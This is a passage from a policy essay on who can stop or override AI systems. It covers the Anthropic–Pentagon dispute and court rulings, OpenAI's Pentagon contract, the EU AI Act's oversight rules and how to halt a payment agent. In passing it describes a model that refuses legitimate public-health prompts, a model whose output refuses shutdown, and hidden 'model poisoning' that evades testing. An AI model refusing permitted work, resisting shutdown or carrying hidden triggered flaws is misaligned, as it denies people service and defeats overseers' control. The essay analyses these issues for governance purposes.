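These statements come from a company with a great deal to gain from them. But the Pentagon, which controls the systems, had a strong reason to produce a counterexample and never did. Instead, it changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might well "alter or even shut off" Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the department's "true concern",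 and that the real danger was "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would deliver a new version with hidden flaws or with its own moral judgements trained in.

The government's second theory is harder to dismiss than its first. A poisoned model could misbehave without any connection to its maker, and if it were trained to do so only in rare circumstances, it could pass any test that failed to recreate them. The court found that the government had offered no evidence that the Pentagon's testing was inadequate and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. It did not find that the testing would catch a poisoned model. Many vendors could in principle slip something into an update, but the government said Anthropic was different because it did not trust the company.

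Anthropic won this argument, but it also exposed a weakness in the company's usage policy, which the court described as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. If a Pentagon office used Claude to compile files on thousands of Americans, Anthropic would not see the prompts, receive an alert or be able to block the next request. If it learned of the breach, perhaps from a newspaper, it could go to court or refuse to supply the next model, but the copy that the Pentagon already had would keep running in the meantime. The Pentagon's power to stop Claude is an architectural guarantee because the Pentagon controls the machines. Anthropic had a contractual guarantee with no right of inspection, so it had to rely on the customer to report its own breach.

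A vendor can train a model to refuse certain requests. This limit is built into the weights, so it works on a closed network without the vendor's help. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. Nobody had intended to obstruct the agency, but a model cannot easily distinguish a public health official asking about disease from someone it should refuse. This makes trained refusals a weak way to enforce a contract. The customer can also test for refusals and reject a model that has too many. Trained refusals are still a form of vendor control, and they became the centre of the appeal that Anthropic lost.

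### Two courts, two statutes

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the other statute but agreed to hear the case quickly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) quotes the court weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

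At the argument on 19 May, two of the three judges seemed to doubt that the lack of a kill switch settled the matter. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who said the model might still "not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao, who called it "a fundamental black box".

Lin ruled first, on 27 August, and mostly for Anthropic. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The statute in her case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as covering covert acts and hacks, and held that openly insisting on a contract term is neither. She noted that Michael had written his justification one business day after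 Hegseth announced the result. But she stressed that the Pentagon remains free to choose another vendor, so the judgment did not give Anthropic a right to have its restrictions accepted.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the statute before that court is broader than the one Lin interpreted. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Writing for the majority, Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, and that the statute does not require a bad motive. The question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).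 The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions and had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. It disagreed with her court on retaliation, concluding that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute and not because of Anthropic's advocacy.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the hostile acts listed beside it, and that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a lawful term the government dislikes. National Law Review suggests that the ruling could also cover ordinary features, such as a software company's ability to cut off a customer who doesn't pay or a developer's ability to push an update.

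Having no back door therefore did not protect Anthropic in Washington. A vendor can still lose its contracts over limits it builds in before delivery, even if it keeps no control afterwards. One that does keep control looks more exposed under this ruling, since it could cut the government off.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*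 that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling allows the Pentagon to continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

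OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, claims that the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It lists three red lines, two of which match Anthropic's. The third rules out high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

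OpenAI argued that other laboratories had relied mainly on usage policies, and that its own limits were "more enforceable" because of how it would supply the model. The model would run only in the cloud, OpenAI would control the safety stack (the classifiers, monitoring and model training that surround a deployed model), and OpenAI staff with security clearances would be "in the loop". The criticism of usage policies was fair, at least if Anthropic's declarations are accurate.

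The contract language is weaker than the list of red lines. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", a term Anthropic had refused to accept. The contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also bars "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of US persons (roughly, citizens and residents), a restriction it ties to a list of existing legal authorities. As written, both clauses mostly forbid what other rules already forbid. They add some protection by making a breach of those rules a breach of contract too, but the contract apparently allows any use that those rules permit.

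The Pentagon writes its own policies and could presumably relax them. OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text supports this only in part. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date in a sentence about testing, but the language on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. It also cites the surveillance statutes by the year Congress passed them, but a government lawyer could argue that the years merely identify the statutes. Another clause may settle the point, but OpenAI did not publish one. When asked, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he was worried about a future dispute over what is legal.

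Critics pointed to a gap in the surveillance clause. Axios reported that it covered private information but not commercially available data, an issue over which Anthropic's talks had partly broken down. On 2 March OpenAI announced additional language stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" and that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking with purchased personal data. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

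The amendment improved the contract by adding an explicit limit on purchased data, close to the one Anthropic had asked for and the Pentagon had refused. It may also explain why Michael thought two days later that a deal with Anthropic was near, though nobody has published the draft he was describing in a form that would settle this.

The new clause still depends on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Amodei had warned the Pentagon that Claude, if used for surveillance, could collect more information about Americans than the user intended. For example, an analyst who asks a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts may get back detailed profiles of two hundred Americans. If nobody intended to monitor them, the Pentagon could argue that it had complied with the clause.

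The selected passages OpenAI published from its agreement lack several terms that matter for override. They contain no definition of "domestic surveillance", no procedure for deciding whether a breach has occurred, no rule about suspending the service during a dispute, and no stated right for OpenAI's staff to see particular records. They also do not include the clause that would give OpenAI what it calls "full discretion" over its safety stack. Outsiders can probably learn more about Anthropic's failed deal, because the government filed months of emails between Amodei and Michael, with draft terms, on the public docket.

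| | Claude Gov, by Anthropic's sworn account | OpenAI's deployment, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| How the Pentagon gets the model | Anthropic hands it over to the Pentagon or a prime contractor | Through the cloud only |
| What the vendor can see | No prompts and no risk scores | Enough to "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines |
| What the vendor can change afterwards | Nothing, unless the Pentagon approves a new model | Its classifiers |
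| What the vendor can do about a breach | Nothing by technical means | Terminate the contract |

### Whether the limits are more enforceable

Cloud deployment gives a vendor power over a model only if the vendor controls some part of the deployment. Cloud companies helped test Claude Gov, and the Pentagon used it through partner platforms, but Anthropic still saw none of that use. OpenAI's claim therefore depends on its statement that it runs the safety stack itself, including the classifiers and their updates. If so, OpenAI has technical powers that Anthropic gave up. Outsiders cannot check this, and even attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software a machine is running, would not show how the software was being used.

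OpenAI's strongest claim for cloud-only deployment is that fully autonomous weapons would require "edge deployment", in which the model runs on the weapon or on hardware near it. This is true of a drone that has to keep working after the enemy jams its radio. But a drone with a working link can send images to a data centre and receive a choice of target. A model in a data centre could also draw up a target list for missiles with no AI on board, and an officer could approve the whole list in a minute. Delay and jamming make a remote model a poor choice for some weapons, so cloud-only deployment probably excludes some uses, but it does not exclude autonomous targeting in general. For the uses it leaves open, OpenAI has to rely on its contract and its classifiers.

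The classifiers cannot easily be engineered to tell whether a request has a lawful purpose, because that depends on orders, warrants and intentions that are mostly not in the prompt. Suppose an analyst gives the model a file of phone locations and asks where the owner sleeps. This may be routine intelligence work if the phone belongs to a foreign officer, but it may breach the contract if the owner is an American journalist. The file might contain only a device number and a list of coordinates, so a classifier would receive much the same input in both cases.

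Classifiers can still catch crude requests, and they could detect that someone had run the same query on 50,000 phones in Ohio. Anthropic could have detected far less. But a classifier can only give grounds for suspicion. To confirm a violation, someone would need to see the analyst's orders, which the Pentagon holds. OpenAI's statement that its architecture lets it "independently verify" compliance therefore seems too strong, since it can observe some of the use independently but needs the Pentagon's help to interpret it.

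The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI has full discretion over software that can refuse requests, so a classifier will eventually block something the Pentagon considers lawful and urgent. The published passages do not specify which side must then give way. If OpenAI must switch the classifier off on request, its control of the safety stack depends on the Pentagon's promise to tolerate it. If OpenAI may leave the classifier on, the Pentagon has accepted almost exactly the risk Michael said he feared from another vendor, that a company could change how a model behaves during an operation.

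The Pentagon's reasons for accepting this are unclear. By the companies' own descriptions of their technology, OpenAI kept more operational control than Anthropic did, although Altman suggested that Anthropic "may have wanted more operational control than we did". The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI to use its powers sparingly because OpenAI had agreed to the words "all lawful purposes". Or those powers may amount to less than OpenAI's post implies. Amodei took the second view and called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a memo to employees that leaked to The Information. But he was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, and the court's account of the memo contains no technical argument for the charge.

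The cleared staff could supply some of the context that classifiers lack, since an engineer who works alongside military users may hear what a project is for and notice when its purpose changes. However, OpenAI does not explain what being "in the loop" involves. Its engineers might approve sensitive uses beforehand, read a sample of logs afterwards, or mainly help users write better prompts. The government grants their clearances and can generally withdraw them. An engineer who discovered a breach in a secret programme could not lawfully describe it to a reporter, and perhaps not to Altman either unless he was cleared to hear it.

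If OpenAI establishes a breach, the remedy it names is termination. "As with any contract, we could terminate it", the company wrote, adding that it did not expect to need to. In one respect this threat is more serious than any available to Anthropic, because a model that runs only in a cloud with OpenAI's participation may stop working when the contract ends. But to stop one misuse, OpenAI would have to withdraw the model from everyone using it under the contract, including people who had done nothing wrong, possibly in wartime. Reluctance to do this would tempt the company to find that no breach had occurred. A right to suspend a single account or project would be more useful, but the published text does not include one.

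Terminating a contract may also not end a government customer's power over the company. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic's cooperation under the Defense Production Act, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Governments can also issue orders about a model directly, as the US government did with Anthropic's in June 2026. OpenAI would have to weigh these possibilities before cutting off the Pentagon, having seen what happened to Anthropic after it only declined to change a clause.

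Overall, OpenAI's limits look more enforceable than Anthropic's were, because OpenAI has some chance of noticing a breach and Anthropic had none. But Anthropic's clauses prohibited two uses even where the law allowed them, while OpenAI's original clauses mostly followed the law. OpenAI's terms are therefore weaker, although the amendment narrowed the gap on surveillance.

### A vendor's veto over an elected government

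Anthropic and OpenAI wanted rights that would let a company restrain the Pentagon, while Hegseth wanted a guarantee that no company could do so. Both sides can call their position human control of AI, but they disagree about which people should have that control.

The government's case starts from accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a programme, while Amodei and Altman answer to boards and investors. Hegseth meant "unelected tech executives" as an insult, but the description is accurate. Anthropic accepts much of this argument, and Amodei wrote in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

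A vendor is also badly placed to judge a particular operation. It may see a prompt without the intelligence that explains it, and the people who have that intelligence may not be allowed to share it. Commanders need to know in advance what their equipment will do. If they build a system from four companies' models, each with its own red lines, they may discover some of those lines only when the system refuses an order. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

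If Anthropic may veto surveillance because its leaders think it wrong, the owner of another laboratory may veto the defence of an ally because he dislikes its prime minister. Anyone who welcomes Anthropic's restrictions would have to accept the same power in the hands of the technology executive they trust least.

Anthropic's supporters can reply that declining to sell something is not a veto. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth boasted that he had plenty. An elected government's right to decide how to fight does not entitle it to a company's product on whatever terms it chooses. Manufacturers also commonly warn that a product is unsafe for some purpose. The people who trained Claude know a good deal about how it fails, so a general who wants to connect it to a weapon should probably hear from them.

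On surveillance, they argue that a "lawful" use is often, in practice, one that the department's own lawyers have approved, and that a court may never examine it if the programme is secret. The law also developed when watching a whole population required an enormous staff, any of whom could object, resign or disclose the programme. A model could do much of the reading for a handful of officials. If the need for so many people's cooperation used to protect the public, a supplier's refusal restores some of that protection. Elections do not fully answer this concern, because a government that can watch its opponents is more likely to win them.

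Specifying what power the vendor has resolves much of the disagreement. The democratic objection is weak when a vendor states a restriction before delivery, because the government can read it, reject it and buy from someone else, and it gets weaker as the number of suppliers grows. If a vendor can block requests at its own discretion during an operation, the objection is strong, since the vendor takes the decision away from the government when there is no time to replace it. Anthropic stated almost all of its restrictions beforehand, and the disputed phone call was the exception. The Pentagon at first justified the designation by citing a power to interfere during operations, which Anthropic did not have.

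The Pentagon can quietly ignore a restriction that the vendor can state but not enforce. Enforcement requires someone to inspect how the Pentagon uses the model, and neither party is well suited to do that. The vendor lacks context and has a commercial interest, and the Pentagon would be inspecting itself. A judge, an inspector general or a congressional committee with access to the logs would have a better claim to the role, and could order a halt without giving a company control of military policy. The people whom the surveillance clauses are supposed to protect have even less access than the vendor. An American whose data went into the model would probably never learn of it, and probably could not enforce a contract between OpenAI and the Pentagon.

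The published terms do not provide for such an inspector. OpenAI wrote in March that the Pentagon planned a working group on AI, privacy and national security, with members from the AI laboratories, the cloud companies and the Pentagon itself.

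## The European Union's requirement that high-risk systems can be stopped

The European Union's AI Act requires that some AI systems can be stopped, so customers don't have to negotiate for that ability. The Act exempts military systems and would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Its rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education, the courts and emergency triage. Annex I covers AI in products that the EU already regulates for safety, such as medical devices.

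### The vendor's duties and the deployer's

Article 14, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the vendor (the Act's "provider") to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The vendor can build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. On a literal reading, a vendor could meet much of the requirement with a good instruction manual.

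The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties, which include monitoring the system and assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities. It must also keep the system logs under its control for at least six months, though a hospital whose triage model runs in the vendor's cloud may control very few of them.

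A legal duty to provide a stop is not itself an architectural guarantee, because a vendor can ignore the law and sell a system without a stop. The regulator may find out only after an accident.

Article 14(4) lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. One concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

| Ability | What the vendor can build in | What rests on procedure |
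|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Displays and alerts | Training, and time to watch |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Reminders and confidence scores | Nearly everything |
| Interpret the output correctly | Explanations of individual results | Professional knowledge |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system | A step at which the output waits for a person, and a way to undo it | Permission to disagree with the machine |
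| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The stop control and the state it leads to | Someone on duty who may use it, and practice in working without the system |

The first three abilities are mostly states of mind. A vendor can display a confidence score beside every patient's ranking but can't ensure that a tired nurse reads it. Engineers can largely build the other two, overriding and stopping, into the architecture, by making the system wait for a person or lose its connection when someone presses a button. The Act doesn't require this, however, because it accepts a stop button "or a similar procedure" and requires all five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

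The Act comes closest to a mandatory approval gate in its rules on remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities. Those authorities can detain or deport someone because of a false match, so the waiver removes the check where a mistake may do the most harm.

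### Who orders the stop, and when it ends

Article 14 requires that high-risk systems can be stopped but does not specify who may order a stop. According to Perez, it also leaves open when that person may act, what counts as a safe state, what happens if the system evades the stop, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. The Act is not unusual in leaving such gaps, since none of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed fully specifies when operation may resume.

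A safe state is harder to define for a triage model than for an escalator. If the stop button freezes the screens on the ward, staff may keep treating patients in an order that was right twenty minutes ago. If it blanks the screens, staff have to sort a full waiting room by hand. The vendor can program either response, but which is safer depends on how many experienced nurses are working that night, which the vendor doesn't know.

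Some systems also act too quickly for anyone to stop them. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver cannot correct the braking as it happens, so a person can at most adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

Article 26 partly fills the gap. It makes the deployer responsible for suspending use and sets a fairly low standard of evidence, since the deployer needs only "reason to consider" that there may be a risk. But the deployer is an organisation, and although its overseers must have "authority", the article doesn't specify whether they can shut the system down for a whole hospital at night. It also doesn't specify what the hospital must establish before switching the system back on.

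Lawmakers were more exact about police searches. Police who use biometric identification on recorded material to look for a particular suspect must generally request authorisation from a judge or a comparable authority within 48 hours at the latest. If the authority refuses, they must stop that use immediately and delete the personal data linked to it. Lawmakers could hardly have written an equally specific rule for every product from exam-grading software to medical scanners, so the Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which are late.

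### Whether people use the power to override

The riders who passed the trapped man near Boston had a working stop button and didn't press it. People who oversee AI can also fail by agreeing with it when it is wrong, which is harder to notice.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and identifies two flaws. First, the policies assume that people can oversee an algorithm's decisions effectively, but the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight required. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms look legitimate and let agencies and vendors shift blame to the person who was supposed to catch the error. The second flaw makes the first worse, because an agency that has appointed an overseer has less reason to ask whether the algorithm was good enough to use.

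A company can therefore benefit from having a human overseer even if that person has no real control. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare vague talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing and point out a legal incentive for it. EU data protection law gives people special protection against decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company may try to avoid this rule by having an employee click "approve". This doesn't always work, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision (Baum and Laux). According to Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act similarly say that adding a person who cannot overturn the output does not take a system out of the high-risk category.

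Regulators would still have trouble telling a real overseer from a nominal one. They can check that a company appointed someone and held a training course, but Bauer calls these a poor proxy for the ability to override. The privacy association IAPP reports that some teams point only to an organisational chart and assume this proves they meet Article 26.

Bauer supports his point with an experiment on knee scans, whose main figure is easy to misread. Researchers at Peking University Third Hospital recruited 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals, ranging from senior specialists in sports medicine to orthopaedic doctors with no training in it. Each clinician checked the same 200 MRI scans for a torn ligament twice, two weeks apart. They worked alone in one round and saw an AI model's diagnosis and confidence level in the other, in random order. The researchers told them not to rely completely on the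 AI and showed them examples of its mistakes, which is roughly the awareness that Article 14 requires.

Clinicians made 8,000 diagnoses with the AI's help and got 290 wrong. Bauer attributes 132 of those 290 errors, or 45.5%, to automation bias. In each of the 132, the AI was wrong and the clinician had read the same scan correctly without it. These errors were 1.7% of all the diagnoses. In another 833 cases, a correct AI diagnosis led a clinician to correct a mistake, and average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%.

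A better measure of override is how often the clinicians resisted the AI when it was wrong. By a rough calculation from the study's breakdown of results, the AI was wrong in about 9% of cases, and the clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in about two thirds of those. When the AI was wrong about a scan they had read correctly on their own, they misdiagnosed it about a quarter of the time.

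Even that may overstate the AI's influence. In about 60 cases, clinicians who had misread a scan on their own read it correctly when shown a wrong AI diagnosis, which probably did little to help them. Clinicians seem to read difficult scans differently from one week to the next, so some of the 132 errors might have happened without the AI.

The clinicians overrode the AI quite often, but all 20 whom the researchers interviewed afterwards denied that it had misled them. This is a problem for a law that requires overseers to be enabled to remain aware of automation bias. The AI also cut the average time per scan from 14 seconds to about 9. An employer would probably welcome the speed, but it left less time for doubt. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the results may not carry over to a busy clinic.

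However, a review of more than a hundred studies, which Wilson and colleagues discuss, found that people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results where people outperformed the AI and worsen them where the AI outperformed people. The knee study is a partial exception, because doctors without sports medicine training rose from 79% accuracy alone to 95.5% with help from an AI that was right about 91% of the time. But if the review's pattern holds elsewhere, human reviewers will contribute less as models improve, and a rule that relies on them to catch errors will become less effective.

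### Better interfaces, training and authority

*Keeping an Eye on AI* accepts that oversight often fails but argues that it can work under the right human, technical and organisational conditions. It proposes judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. People can achieve this by taking over when the AI fails, by catching its errors, or by reaching a "synergy" in which the two together outperform either alone. Synergy is the most demanding, and it is the standard that the review of a hundred studies applied. A doctor who does not improve a triage model's average accuracy may still be very useful when the model crashes.

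Interface design can probably help people catch errors. The knee researchers identified a range of outputs in which the AI was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. They estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis in that range would cut automation bias by 41.7%, but the figure comes from recombining answers from the first two rounds, and they did not test the change on anyone. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, another simulation, found that hiding poor predictions helped when the person was better than the AI, but that showing everything was preferable when the AI was better. A vendor that sells the same product to specialists and beginners therefore cannot build one interface that is best for both.

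Employers have to supply much of the rest, because no vendor can build time or authority into a product. Baum and Laux think an overseer needs capacity, information and authority, and *Beyond Automation*, on medical responsibility, adds time and independence. In a study of AI that shortlists job applicants, *Check the box!* found that how thoroughly people checked the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions. It also offered first evidence that both the technology and the organisation around it matter.

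So far, more remedies have been recommended than tested. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that earlier reviews generally recommended remedies such as training and explanations without pooling evidence on whether these work. Two of the reviews proposed keeping a human in the loop, which is the arrangement in which the problem arises. Individual experiments have tested some remedies, including one on interfaces meant to force users to think before accepting the AI's answer.

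Before using an algorithm, an agency would, under Green's proposal, have to justify using it at all and show empirical support for the kind of oversight it proposed. It could go ahead only after public review and democratic approval. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", but it does not require a trial with the sort of people who will do the job. For a triage model, such a trial could be as simple as planting some wrong rankings and counting how many the nurses catch.

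*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, relaxed the Act's general rule on training in July 2026. Vendors and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to help staff learn about AI, but need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. Article 26 still requires trained overseers for high-risk systems, but that duty does not apply yet.

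### The Commission's access to general-purpose models

The Act also provides for inspection, and an important part of this is already in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had enforcement powers over companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models can perform many kinds of task, and other companies build products on them.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lets the Commission demand documents from a developer. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,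 whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI work there by invitation and have no comparable rights. A developer cannot choose or dismiss the Commission as its inspector. But the Commission's legal right still depends on the developer's compliance, because the developer holds the model and has to open the connection. The fine is meant to deter developers from refusing.

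The Digital Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office further powers over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or companies in the same group, make both. The office can request information, inspect premises, impose fines and order a system off the market. A hospital that deploys another company's model stays under national supervision. If a national authority asks the office to act on a system the office supervises, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. That may be acceptable for an investigation, but it is too slow to protect patients from a system that is already failing.

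The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are only a few months old, so there is little practice to judge them by. They may have some effect before the Commission formally uses them, since a developer that knows it can demand access has a reason to answer its informal questions. Their effectiveness depends largely on whether the AI Office can hire people able to test a frontier model and understand the results. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to provide enough permanent staff with in-depth expertise, probably because lawmakers were not confident that the staff were already there.

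### The delay, and contracts in the meantime

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Its main reasons were that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Both are real obstacles, but the delay means the Act will not oblige vendors of hiring or triage systems to provide a stop until December 2027.

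If a vendor lawfully puts even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new requirements apply, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. For example, a vendor could launch a triage model in November 2027 and sell it for years without the stop that Article 14 requires. The Omnibus also moved industrial machinery, where an emergency stop has an obvious purpose, out of the Act's direct requirements. It requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

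Bauer argues that if anything determines whether a human fallback is real before late 2027, it will be contracts. A customer cannot tell from an AI product's output whether the people behind it could still do the work themselves, and he thinks they lose this ability precisely when the AI is good. He therefore wants suppliers to promise to pay customers if the fallback fails, because a supplier without capable staff would hesitate to make an expensive promise. The payment must be enough to compensate the customer but still affordable for the supplier.

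Courts must also be willing to enforce the payment clause. Since a UK Supreme Court ruling in 2015, English law has treated such a clause as an unenforceable penalty only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer thinks that preserving human skill could count as such an interest, but he knows of no court that has accepted this. His argument rests on a mathematical model that he calibrated mainly from legal sources, with no data on how real contracts perform. He discloses that he runs a compliance consultancy, and such firms may benefit if customers take his advice.

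A hospital can copy Article 14 into its purchase contract. It can require a stop that its own staff control, a test of that stop before it pays, and access to the system's logs. A large hospital group may well get these terms, but a small clinic will more likely have to accept the vendor's standard ones.

Patients and job applicants, whom Article 14 is meant to protect, are not parties to these contracts and usually cannot enforce them. In February 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for them to sue. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, will require companies to disclose evidence and let courts presume that a product was defective when its technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A patient can use these rules to seek compensation after an injury,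 but not to have the system switched off beforehand.

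## Stopping an AI agent from inside and from outside the model

A law can require an AI agent to have a stop button, but it isn't obvious what the button should stop. An agent combines a model with ordinary software, and people can try to stop either one.

### From request to action

Suppose a furniture company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. A conventional program on the company's server holds the agent's credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys for the company's email and bank account. When an invoice arrives, the program sends the model text containing the invoice, the company's instructions and a list of available actions. The model returns text, perhaps a request to pay £4,200 into a certain account. The program checks the form of the request and sends it to the bank with the company's key. The bank makes the payment and returns a confirmation, which the program adds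 to the text before calling the model again. This loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished.

The model has no key and no connection to the bank, so if the program ignores the model's request, nobody gets paid. Likewise, as Perez points out, output in which a model refuses to shut down has no effect unless a program acts on it.

People can stop an AI agent from inside the model by adding an instruction to the model's input, which works only if the model's output changes in response. They can also stop it from outside by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, so that the agent's software cannot carry out the action the model requests.

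### Two ways to stop a payment agent

A bookkeeper at the furniture company notices that the agent has paid the same supplier twice. The agent still has forty invoices waiting, has scheduled a dozen payments for Friday, and has delegated the overseas invoices to a second agent. A currency firm runs that second agent on its own server, with separate access to the furniture company's account.

When the user types "stop paying invoices", the program passes the message to the model, and the next output most likely contains no payment request. The model might also produce requests to cancel Friday's payments and stop the second agent, along with a list of half-finished invoices. The bank couldn't wind things down as neatly, because it doesn't know what the agent was in the middle of doing.

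But the model might apply her instruction only to the supplier who was paid twice. Or the program might deliver her message only after the agent has finished the whole queue. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes two browser agents, from Browser Use and Perplexity, that users cannot easily redirect once they have sent a task.

The finance director instead has the bank revoke the program's key. The bank then rejects the program's payment requests, even if the model keeps producing them. This protection is architectural if every payment needs that key. If the program can also use a company card saved in a supplier's online shop, the agent may still be able to pay that supplier.

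Revoking the key is also cruder than a good response from the model. The bank has already accepted Friday's payments and may still make them. The second agent has separate access, so it can keep running. If the program lost access after paying an invoice but before recording the payment, whoever restarts the agent may pay that invoice again.

| What the company does | Who has to act | What may continue |
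|---|---|---|
| Tells the model to stop | Anyone who can write to the agent | Everything, if the model's output still requests payments |
| Has access to the model cut off | The model's vendor | Requests the program has already received, the second agent and Friday's payments |
| Ends the program | The company or its cloud provider | The second agent and Friday's payments; other software may restart the program |
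| Revokes the payment key | The bank | The second agent, Friday's payments and anything that needs no bank key, such as email |
| Cuts power to the program's server | The data centre | The second agent and Friday's payments, possibly with no usable logs of what happened |

Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the program's server, the model's servers, the underlying chips and the power supply. Different firms often control these places, and none of the legal instruments he surveyed provides for halting an agent at several of them at once. The furniture company would therefore have to call the bank and the currency firm itself, and it might forget some of the tasks the agent had handed on.

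Perez proposes that, for some actions, the law require a delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect. A bank would hold a transfer before settling it, for example, and a computer would keep a deleted file recoverable. If the bank held every payment the agent requested until the next morning, the company could cancel the duplicate payments on the afternoon the bookkeeper noticed them. Suppliers would wait a day longer for their money, which most could probably tolerate. A delay would be much less acceptable if the agent ordered blood for a hospital, and Perez would make exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

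### The limits of each kind of stop

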